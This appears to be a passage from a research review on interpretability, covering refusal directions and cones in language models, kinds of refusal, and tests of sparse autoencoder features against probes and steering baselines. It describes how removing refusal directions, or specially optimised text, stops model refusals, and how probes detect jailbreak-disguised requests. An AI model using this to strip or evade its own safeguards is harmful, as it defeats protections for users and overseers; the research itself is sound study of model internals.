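Wollschläger and colleagues looked for several directions that each control refusal. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions built from a few perpendicular ones. A two-dimensional cone contains every combination

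λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂

in which b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and neither λ is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. The effect became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

A cone can appear even if the model uses only one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along a unit vector c is above 0.6, and that this component is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Let b₁ and b₂ lie 45 degrees on either side of c. Removing a direction at an angle θ to c from the harmful request leaves a component of 1 − cos²θ, so removing b₁ leaves 0.5 and the refusal stops. Adding b₁ at length one to the harmless request gives cos 45° = 0.71, which causes a refusal. Every direction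 between b₁ and b₂ is closer to c and so has a larger effect in both cases, which makes the whole cone appear to control refusal only because it overlaps with c.

This explanation is less plausible for five dimensions. The smallest equal angle c can make with five perpendicular directions is about 63 degrees. Removing any one of them would then leave a component of 0.8, so the model would still refuse.

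Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test than perpendicularity. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other as prominent as before in the activations at every layer. Some perpendicular directions failed this test. For example, removing a direction perpendicular to the original difference of means still weakened the difference of means in later layers, as we would expect if the network partly computes one from the other.

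They still found several directions that passed and were independent of the original direction and of one another. Each new direction affected refusal less than the one before, but clearly more than a random vector did. In the smallest Gemma model, removing several of these directions together had more effect than removing fewer. Combining difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions contribute separately.

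Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions in their search towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the original direction, so the search may have missed more distinct mechanisms. Finding a direction that can control refusal also does not show that the model relies on it for ordinary requests. The team did show that specially optimised text could suppress one of the independent directions, so inputs can at least affect it.

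### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of such cases in three models. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

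Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal directions were similar across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions varied more. This is compatible with the Gemma result, because the safety-related directions in Gemma were closer to one another than to the directions for incomplete or impossible requests. The variation in harmfulness directions fits the 2023 commenter's suspicion that models combine several kinds of harm.

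Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning a single control knob. In at least one exception, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rate at its starting value of 50%. The directions also changed how the models refused. One made them stress that they were not human, and another made them briefly express confusion.

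Results varied more when directions were removed. Removing the direction computed from a single set of cases reversed between 0% and 74% of refusals, depending on the set and the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 70% to 87%. The paper's text describes a collapse of safety refusals when the main safety direction is removed, which is hard to reconcile with its table of pooled results, where only 2% to 14% of refusals were reversed.

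A shared component could explain why adding a direction works much more consistently than removing it. Suppose each of the 11 directions combines a shared direction c with a separate part, and the separate parts are perpendicular to c and to each other. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, each direction has a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with c. Adding any of them pushes the activation strongly along c, but removing one leaves half of the component along c. Removing the average of all 11 leaves only about 8% of that component, because averaging mostly cancels the separate parts. In this example, the model has one control shared by all refusals and 11 other directions that affect the form they take.

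Joad and colleagues reach a similar view. They decomposed the directions with sparse autoencoders and found a small core of shared features and a longer list of specialised ones. After they removed the safety direction, refusal rates were still roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were incomplete, were unsupported or treated the model as human. The strong evidence for sufficiency therefore does not extend to every kind of refusal.

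The prediction that refusal has only one direction, unlike the claim that one direction is sufficient, was published before its main tests. Arditi's preview described its findings as strong evidence that refusal occupies a one-dimensional subspace. The 2025 and 2026 experiments could have supported this by finding nothing outside that subspace. Instead, they found other directions that control refusal, a separate direction for harmfulness, and differences between kinds of refusal, so the prediction *failed*. However, the linear representation hypothesis does not require each behaviour to have just one direction, and the additional directions are themselves linear. The tests of uniqueness also used models with at most 14 billion parameters, whereas the original result covered models up to five times larger.

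## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders interpretable?

The researchers who studied refusal started with a behaviour and looked for a direction that controlled it. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, without a target behaviour. Many researchers hoped people could name these directions. Some also hoped they would be the units in which the model computes, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

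### A forecast from artificial data

If superposition is real, each activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. An algorithm that learns to rebuild millions of activations, using only a few directions for each, should therefore recover the network's features. Elhage and colleagues described this approach in 2022 and noted that methods for it already existed, called sparse coding and dictionary learning. They thought every approach they had considered for undoing superposition could work in toy models but looked very difficult in large language models. The paper's current web version includes a passage that sounds more optimistic, but it cites a later result, so it is not an advance prediction.

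In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture. They built artificial activations from known random directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions and only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times too large. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

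They then predicted that if researchers could train large enough dictionaries and work out why real activations behaved differently from artificial ones, they could probably identify the features that small language models use, "insofar as they exist". They also expected this to solve the problems that superposition causes for interpretability. Their own first attempt on a small language model had gone badly, since dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different features. Sharkey later suspected that they had not trained the dictionaries for long enough.

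The auxiliary assumption that people can name the features rests on the idea that superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When they trained a network without superposition, its neurons still responded to mixtures of inputs. They had initially expected such a network to perform somewhat worse but to have neurons that each responded to one kind of input.

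Bricken and colleagues use a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, to show that a unit can be hard to name for reasons other than superposition. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the mixed neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. They argue that sparse autoencoders avoid this particular problem because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to predict tokens.

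### The training loss

For an activation x, the first half of a sparse autoencoder calculates a strength for each entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is a reading vector and bᵢ a constant. The second half rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average:

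‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active entries and is weighted by λ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version, which multiplies each strength by the length of its direction so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

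In the earlier toy example, a strongly French text that is mildly a question has the activation (2.6, 1.8). A dictionary with the true "French" and "question" directions rebuilds it with strengths 3 and 1, for a penalty of 4 (with λ = 1). A dictionary with one entry per axis needs strengths of 2.6 and 1.8, for a penalty of 4.4. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the dictionary with the true features has the lower loss.

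However, a single entry pointing at (2.6, 1.8) does better still, because it needs a strength of only √(2.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.16. In general, two perpendicular features with strengths a and b need a total strength of a + b as separate entries but only √(a² + b²) as a combined one. If two features often occur together and the dictionary has spare entries, training can therefore favour an entry for the combination. An entry for "French question" would be easy to name, even though the network in this example has no such feature.

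The penalty also shrinks the strengths. A commenter on the interim report gave the example of an autoencoder with one entry that has to rebuild the number 2. With λ = 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1.5 rather than 2. Later designs try to correct this shrinkage.

### How people scored the features

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) measured interpretability automatically. A language model read texts that activated a feature, wrote a description of the feature, and then used that description to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description was useless for prediction. The paper lists the results for the first five features in one dictionary.

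| Description written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

*Features from the residual stream at layer 1.*

The highest-scoring feature seems to respond to unrelated things. The score measures whether a description predicts the feature's activity, and a description can do that by listing those unrelated things.

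Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features from each of several methods, including random directions, the model's own axes and two standard statistical techniques. The sparse autoencoder's features scored far higher overall, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were no better than features from independent component analysis, one of the standard techniques, and in the final layer they showed hardly any improvement. Late features may be harder to describe because they relate more to the model's next output than to the text so far, and the describing model was given only that text.

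Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model, and one of them scored samples of neurons and autoencoder features by hand for interpretability. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the features and 0 for the neurons.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code, many of which responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images. They checked how specific a few of these features were by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The researchers chose those few because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings show that clear features exist but not how common they are.

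The dictionaries were also incomplete. They left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, with fewer than 300 entries active per token on average. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

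In August 2024, Anthropic described two stricter tests. For the first, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a given concept, such as sarcasm or the placebo effect. The researchers picked features that were active on only one sentence of a pair, and a model that had seen other examples of the feature guessed which sentence had activated it. In the second, the model saw two features and one text and guessed which feature the text was more likely to activate. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

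The team used the first test because features repeatedly turned out to be narrower than they seemed. A feature that appeared to represent flowers, for instance, might respond to a description of one kind of flower and not another. The team warned that the tests captured only one notion of interpretability. They also chose their final measures partly because these improved as the training loss fell, assuming that a lower loss means better features. The measures therefore can't provide independent evidence for that assumption, but they are still useful for comparing autoencoder designs. Several newer designs scored better on them than the standard one.

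The same update tested a way to name features without example texts. The researchers gave a model the words "The meaning of the word X is" and inserted a feature's direction at the position of X. For a feature active on "big", the model completed the sentence with "big". For an early feature active on Michael Jordan's surname, the model produced "he is the greatest of all time" at one strength but never produced his name. The method worked less often on larger models.

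Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, opened a play-money prediction market on a related question, *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* In September 2024 it stood at 50% with almost nothing staked, and no record of its outcome has turned up. The outcome would be little evidence of whether the features are interpretable at all, because the market concerned a new training recipe.

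### Games with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with. Researchers come closer to having such a list for networks trained on board games, because they know the state of the board and can use linear probes to read it from the network's activations. A method that recovers a network's features should find the ones that linear probes found in Othello-GPT.

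The first result, reported in a March 2024 post titled *Research Report: Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, was poor. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested hundreds of autoencoders on networks trained on Othello and chess, where a true feature might be "there is a knight on F3". The better autoencoders recovered much more of the board, but less than linear probes did.

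Othello may be an unusually hard case. Halfway through a game, more than thirty squares hold a disc, and each disc belongs to either the player to move or the opponent, so dozens of board features are active at once. A method that assumes few active features might well miss them. The directions exist, the network uses them, and people can name them, but the sparse autoencoder doesn't reliably find them. That is a failure of the sparsity assumption and doesn't count against the linear representation hypothesis.

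### Good scores from random networks

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. The automated interpretability scores and other quality measures were broadly similar to those for trained transformers, across model sizes and layers.

A random network probably gets a high score partly because it still receives real text. It gives each token its own vector, so different words produce different activations. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active only on the word "nature", and a language model will describe that feature perfectly. The high score then reflects the structure of text rather than anything the network learned.

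The result prompted a forum thread called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (The salmon comes from a brain-scanning experiment in which careless statistics made a dead fish appear to have brain activity.) One participant blamed the scoring method and said they would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse when people examine them properly. They quoted a 2023 control in which Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a randomised version of their one-layer model. Many of its features responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them.

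The reply is a good one, but if automated scores can't distinguish a trained network from a random one, a high average score is weak evidence for anything about the trained network. That leaves the human judgement that the trained network's features are more abstract. Features that respond to a concept in several languages and in images support that judgement, because a feature that detected only a single word wouldn't respond to all of these.

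*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead, for example by fixing its directions at random values. These partly randomised autoencoders scored nearly as well on interpretability as fully trained ones, though defenders can again argue that the scores are too crude to detect the difference. That argument doesn't apply to a separate test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. Ordinary autoencoders recovered only about a tenth of those features while explaining around 70% of the variance, a far worse result than in the 2022 experiment.

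The prediction that people can name the features is *confirmed in part*. agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that many features are uninterpretable but a good portion are interpretable, which is about right. In the first studies, the features were much easier to name than neurons, as the 2022 argument implied. But a dictionary can contain many nameable features without having recovered anything that training put in the model.

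### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Sharkey and colleagues also made a more specific prediction in 2022. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right", so two autoencoders of the right size should learn the same true features even if they start from different random weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 entries were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in other layers, models and autoencoder designs.

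Some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained with different random seeds comes from the choice of method. Those with the original kind of sparsity penalty were more consistent than those with a newer design that allows a fixed number of active entries. Bricken and colleagues had also reported similar features in different models, which they took as a sign that features have "some existence beyond individual models". Some features probably are robust in this way. But the model's units can't depend on the seed used to train an autoencoder, so if 70% of the features change with the seed, most of them can't be treated as the model's units.

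The seed prediction applied only to dictionaries of the right size, and a defender could say that Paulo and Belrose used the wrong size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something, while others only replaced entries that it already had.

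This alone might mean that the larger dictionary was closer to the truth. So they also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and found that these were often sums of simpler directions. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. No dictionary size therefore gives a list that is both complete and made of basic parts. Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are often compounds, as we'd expect, since using one entry for "French question" is sparser than using separate entries for "French" and "question".

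Features also split as dictionaries grow. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature for apostrophes before an "s", another for contractions like "we'll" and a third for contractions like "don't". One can reasonably argue that larger dictionaries simply capture finer distinctions. The model may well use all three features, along with the broader category.

Feature absorption is harder to defend. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studied features for a word's first letter. Suppose one entry represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short", so both should be active on "short". The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry and leaving the general entry inactive. Anyone who looks at the general entry's top examples will call it "starts with S", and that name will be right nearly everywhere, but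 the entry won't activate on "short". The flower feature that missed some flowers may be another case.

### Effects on the model's output

The best argument that a dictionary contains units the model uses comes from interventions. Bricken and colleagues point out that the training loss doesn't use a feature's effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as a check. The effects are use-novel evidence in Worrall's sense, meaning evidence that wasn't used to construct the hypothesis it supports.

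Cunningham and colleagues ran such a check on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". They replaced the strengths of some features with those from a version of the sentence with a different name in place of "Bob". They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the changed sentence. They needed to replace fewer features than principal components, which are a standard way to break up data, and the total change to the activations was smaller. In another test, removing one apostrophe feature mainly reduced the model's prediction of a following "s". Templeton and colleagues found that changing a feature's strength altered Claude's behaviour in ways that fitted the feature's name.

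These results show that the directions affect the output in sensible ways, but not that they are the model's own units, because a direction that combines features would pass the same tests. In the toy example, the unit vector for "French question" is about (0.82, 0.57). Its dot product is 0.95 with the French direction and 0.32 with the question direction. Adding it to an activation makes the text more French and more of a question, as its name suggests, although the network represents only the two separate features.

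Researchers who use dictionaries to trace a computation often include an "error" term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. As agarriga explains, if that term matters for the behaviour being studied, the dictionary has missed something relevant. Researchers can therefore test whether a dictionary captures what matters for one behaviour at a time, which is a more modest goal than a complete list of features. In a later comment on the 2022 report, Sharkey himself wrote that sparse autoencoders probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features, and that the ones they learn are probably too fine-grained.

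The prediction that sparse autoencoders would recover the model's own units *failed*, at least for the designs tested so far. Paulo and Belrose still regard the features as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, but this is also disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that the features do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

The forecast also assumed that the sparsest description of the activations is the one the model uses, and that each feature has one direction, so its failure does not refute the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that many concepts instead form continuous curves or surfaces. An autoencoder may use many dictionary entries to cover such a shape, each for a small part of it. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling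 in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), this can in some conditions take up so many entries that the autoencoder learns far fewer features than it has entries.

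## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods, as some forecast?

A sparse autoencoder could miss most of a model's true features and still be useful for tasks such as detecting harmful requests or steering the model's replies. Usefulness is also easier to test, since comparing two methods on a task doesn't require a list of those features. Some people also made numerical forecasts, which is rare in this field.

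### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. He had long complained that interpretability researchers presented appealing examples instead of tools that could compete with other methods. Researchers had already done the first three things he predicted in other work. He thought the other seven were less likely, and said several of them would matter only if the result beat an existing method. Templeton and colleagues published the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, later that month.

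| | What the paper would contain | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | yes |
| 2 | Researchers pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 20% | no |
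| 5 | A model that loses unwanted abilities when it runs through an autoencoder whose training data never used them | 20% | no |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | no |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | no |
| 8 | Detecting abnormal inputs without examples of them | 15% | no |
| 9 | Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | no |
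| 10 | Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit features already found | 5% | no |

Casper judged the outcomes himself. He counted Anthropic's experiments on safety-relevant features towards item 3 but not item 6, because Anthropic had not shown that the method could compete with others. When a reader asked whether steering Claude with features counted as a practical task, he replied that nobody had compared it with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

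Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was his probability. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures cost exactly 1 point, for a total of −0.74. Since every item subtracts p and every success adds 1, the score is also the number of successes minus the number he expected:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

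The score therefore measures the paper against the forecast, and Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed. The numbers give little support for this. If the items were independent, his probabilities imply a standard deviation of about 1.02 successes, so a shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable. Three successes followed by seven failures was the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 25%. Judging item 6 a success would also have changed the score from −0.74 to +0.26.

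The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy as the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The squared differences for Casper's ten predictions add up to 0.2226, so his Brier score is about 0.022. If his probabilities were exactly right, he could have expected a score of about 0.10. He may therefore have been too cautious, though ten related predictions about one paper can't establish that.

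The forecast that Anthropic's paper would not show sparse autoencoders competing with other methods is *confirmed*. This is only indirect evidence about what sparse autoencoders can do, because the forecast was about what one company would publish, and Anthropic may not have attempted most of the items.

### Markets and a second list

A question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had a deadline a year later. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve "yes" if researchers publicly achieved at least eight of the items by 26 May 2025, with a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The question stood at 16% at one point, with 15 people trading, and resolved "no" on 2 June. Since the first three items had already happened, "yes" required five of the remaining seven. The question would have resolved "no" whether researchers had achieved none of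 those seven or four, so the result is of little help in judging how much progress they made.

In late 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next paper on sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. This time, every prediction required a result competitive with other methods. He put the chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data at 60%, up from 25% in May. He put the other seven, which included detecting anomalies and finding new attacks on the model, at between 10% and 20%.

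Rohin Shah objected that if his team at Google DeepMind got a good result on any one item, it would probably publish that alone, and that it might instead publish a negative result or a use that wasn't on the list. He therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100%, but they added up to 165%. He recommended fixed dates instead, because "the next paper" depends on how a team divides up its work. Casper answered that expecting 1.65 successes did not seem crazy to him, but agreed that Shah had a good point. He promised not to complain if a paper did only one of the things really well. No scoring of this second list has turned up.

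Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, had asked a broader question on the forecasting site Metaculus: would someone, within a year, use sparse autoencoders or a similar method on a practical task and beat the baselines, the simpler methods that a new one should outperform? The forecast stood at 63% when Casper wrote about it, which he thought was surprisingly low. No record of how the question resolved has turned up either, so this report does not score the forecast. Even a "yes" might have rested on one narrow success, and the tests that researchers published in 2025 were much broader.

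### Probes built from features

A linear probe can use all the numbers in an activation, including those that match the training labels only by coincidence. A probe limited to a few interpretable features has fewer such coincidences to fit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues therefore hypothesised that features from sparse autoencoders would help most when the data was poor.

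The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. Its main results came from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task, it trained a linear probe on the autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. It compared this probe with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly, including an ordinary linear probe.

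With so many methods, at least one will do well on any given test by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a practitioner would gain from adding feature probes to the other methods. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, then measured only that method on separate test data. They did this once with feature probes among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, feature probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average test performance.

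Feature probes also gave no meaningful average improvement under the harder conditions, whether the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels.

In eight further tests, the new data differed in kind from the training data, and ordinary linear probes generally did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, unlike the multilingual features in Claude that Templeton and colleagues described.

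In 2024, an Anthropic team reported that probes trained on sparse autoencoder features slightly outperformed probes trained on raw activations on a biology task. The team combined information from all the tokens in a text by taking each feature's highest value. To make the comparison fair, it did the same for each number in the raw activations. But the highest values may come from different tokens, and combining them then produces an activation that doesn't represent any of those tokens.

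Kantamneni and colleagues found that how often feature probes beat ordinary probes depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Feature probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the feature probes could use the whole text. The latter figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, by learning which ones to attend to.

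The features also seemed good at exposing faults in datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that were labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled examples, the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the same faulty labels. But the researchers then found that the ordinary probe could also be used to expose such errors.

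They also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team accepted that some future form might be useful, but said this was different from believing that current ones are.

### Disguised harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a task that matters for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. (This Smith also wrote the essay against the strong feature hypothesis.) To see whether the probes worked on unfamiliar data, the team tested them on another 3,850 examples from different datasets,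 with new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues expected feature probes to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but not on familiar data, where ordinary probes have the advantage of being trained directly for the task. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Probes with about five or more features were also nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, which the team describes as the opposite of what it had predicted.

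The team's original autoencoders had not been trained on Gemma's own chat replies, so the team trained them further on conversations. The single best feature then became a much better detector, but probes trained on the autoencoder features still did worse than the ordinary probe. An ordinary probe also did slightly worse on rebuilt activations than on the originals, so part of the gap came from information that the autoencoder lost.

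Here too, the features helped the team find problems in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and the corrections presumably also improved the ordinary probe. The final scores therefore understate what the features contributed, although the team thinks it could probably have found the problems in other ways.

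Both teams predicted that feature probes would generalise better than ordinary probes, and the prediction failed in both studies. Each team stated it in the same publication as the result. Had the prediction succeeded, that would be weak evidence that it was made in advance, but researchers have little reason to invent an expectation that their own experiment contradicts.

Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort to other research, partly because of the probing results. Others had also reported poor results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and the few clear successes seemed narrow. In one, switching off features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when labelled data was scarce. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they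 beat other methods.

### Steering and the reply to AxBench

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested methods for getting a model to include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

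which gives 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1. If any rating is 0, the overall rating counts as 0. A method therefore can't make up for ignoring the instruction by mentioning baseball constantly. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, and simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than either sparse autoencoders or LoRA.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that sparse autoencoders did poorly on AxBench partly because of the feature labels, which a language model had written. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents statistics, turning it up won't steer the model toward baseball, even if it steers well toward statistics. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these labels with tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, and matched a tag to a feature if the feature was active mostly on posts with that tag. They removed rare tags and features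 that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, where AxBench had used one for all.

On several forums, the features then performed about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. The method also worked at a layer and on forums that the researchers had not used to tune it. When they stopped selecting features for their effect on the output, performance dropped only modestly. This is good evidence that many of the features influence the model rather than merely correlate with a topic.

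The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark and did not run it on their new labels. Prompting scored higher with those labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Keeping only the 50 best matches also makes the task easier. AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a concept chosen in advance, whereas this experiment tested whether some features can steer towards some concepts. Despite the paper's full title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, prompting remained better overall.

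The gap between steering with features and prompting mostly closed when answers were judged only on whether they included the concept. Steering apparently still did worse on fluency or on following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it more useful for research than for products.

### From linear representation to usefulness

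A linear probe finds a single direction, so it relies on linear representation just as a sparse autoencoder does, and its beating one does not count against the linear hypothesis. If anything, the nearly perfect detection of disguised harmful requests favours the weak form of the hypothesis, because the probe achieved it with a weighted sum of activations.

Predicting that features will beat an ordinary probe requires several extra assumptions, including that the concept in the task corresponds to something the model represents. A commenter on the DeepMind report imagined a model with a feature that closely, but not perfectly, matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A sparse autoencoder that found this feature would describe the model correctly but still perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels.

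The autoencoder must also find the relevant features and lose little information about them. If a concept is represented by one of the curves that Bhalla and colleagues describe rather than by a single direction, a probe that uses only a few of the curve's dictionary entries may miss part of the concept.

Even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a probe that uses few features does not necessarily generalise better. Suppose a property is the sum of 50 features of equal strength. If the features vary independently, the sum of any five correlates with the whole at only √(5/50) ≈ 0.32, while an ordinary probe can add up all 50. If the features tend to occur together in the training data, five would be enough there, and the weakness would appear only in data where they no longer did. This would look much like DeepMind's result, even with a sound dictionary and a correct linear hypothesis.

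Marks, whose experiments with XORs complicated the search for truth directions, objected that the DeepMind team's experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about sparse autoencoders. A member of the team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. The experiments can't show which explanation is right. The team lists several possible causes in its report and suspects a mixture.

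Finally, the features must add something researchers can't get more directly. When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can train a probe for it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues for the use in its title and against using sparse autoencoders to act on known concepts. The DeepMind team also thinks they have most promise for exploration, and the question marks in its own data are a small example. Marks sees more value in cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, he and others removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels. Later work found that deleting gendered words did well on the same task.

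Prompting can steer a model whatever form its internal representations take, so its success is not evidence against linear directions. Poor steering along a direction that does represent a concept would be more of a problem for the hypothesis, and according to Jørgensen and Hansen, every linear steering method in AxBench did rather poorly. Their own result suggests that bad labels explain some of this, at least for sparse autoencoders.

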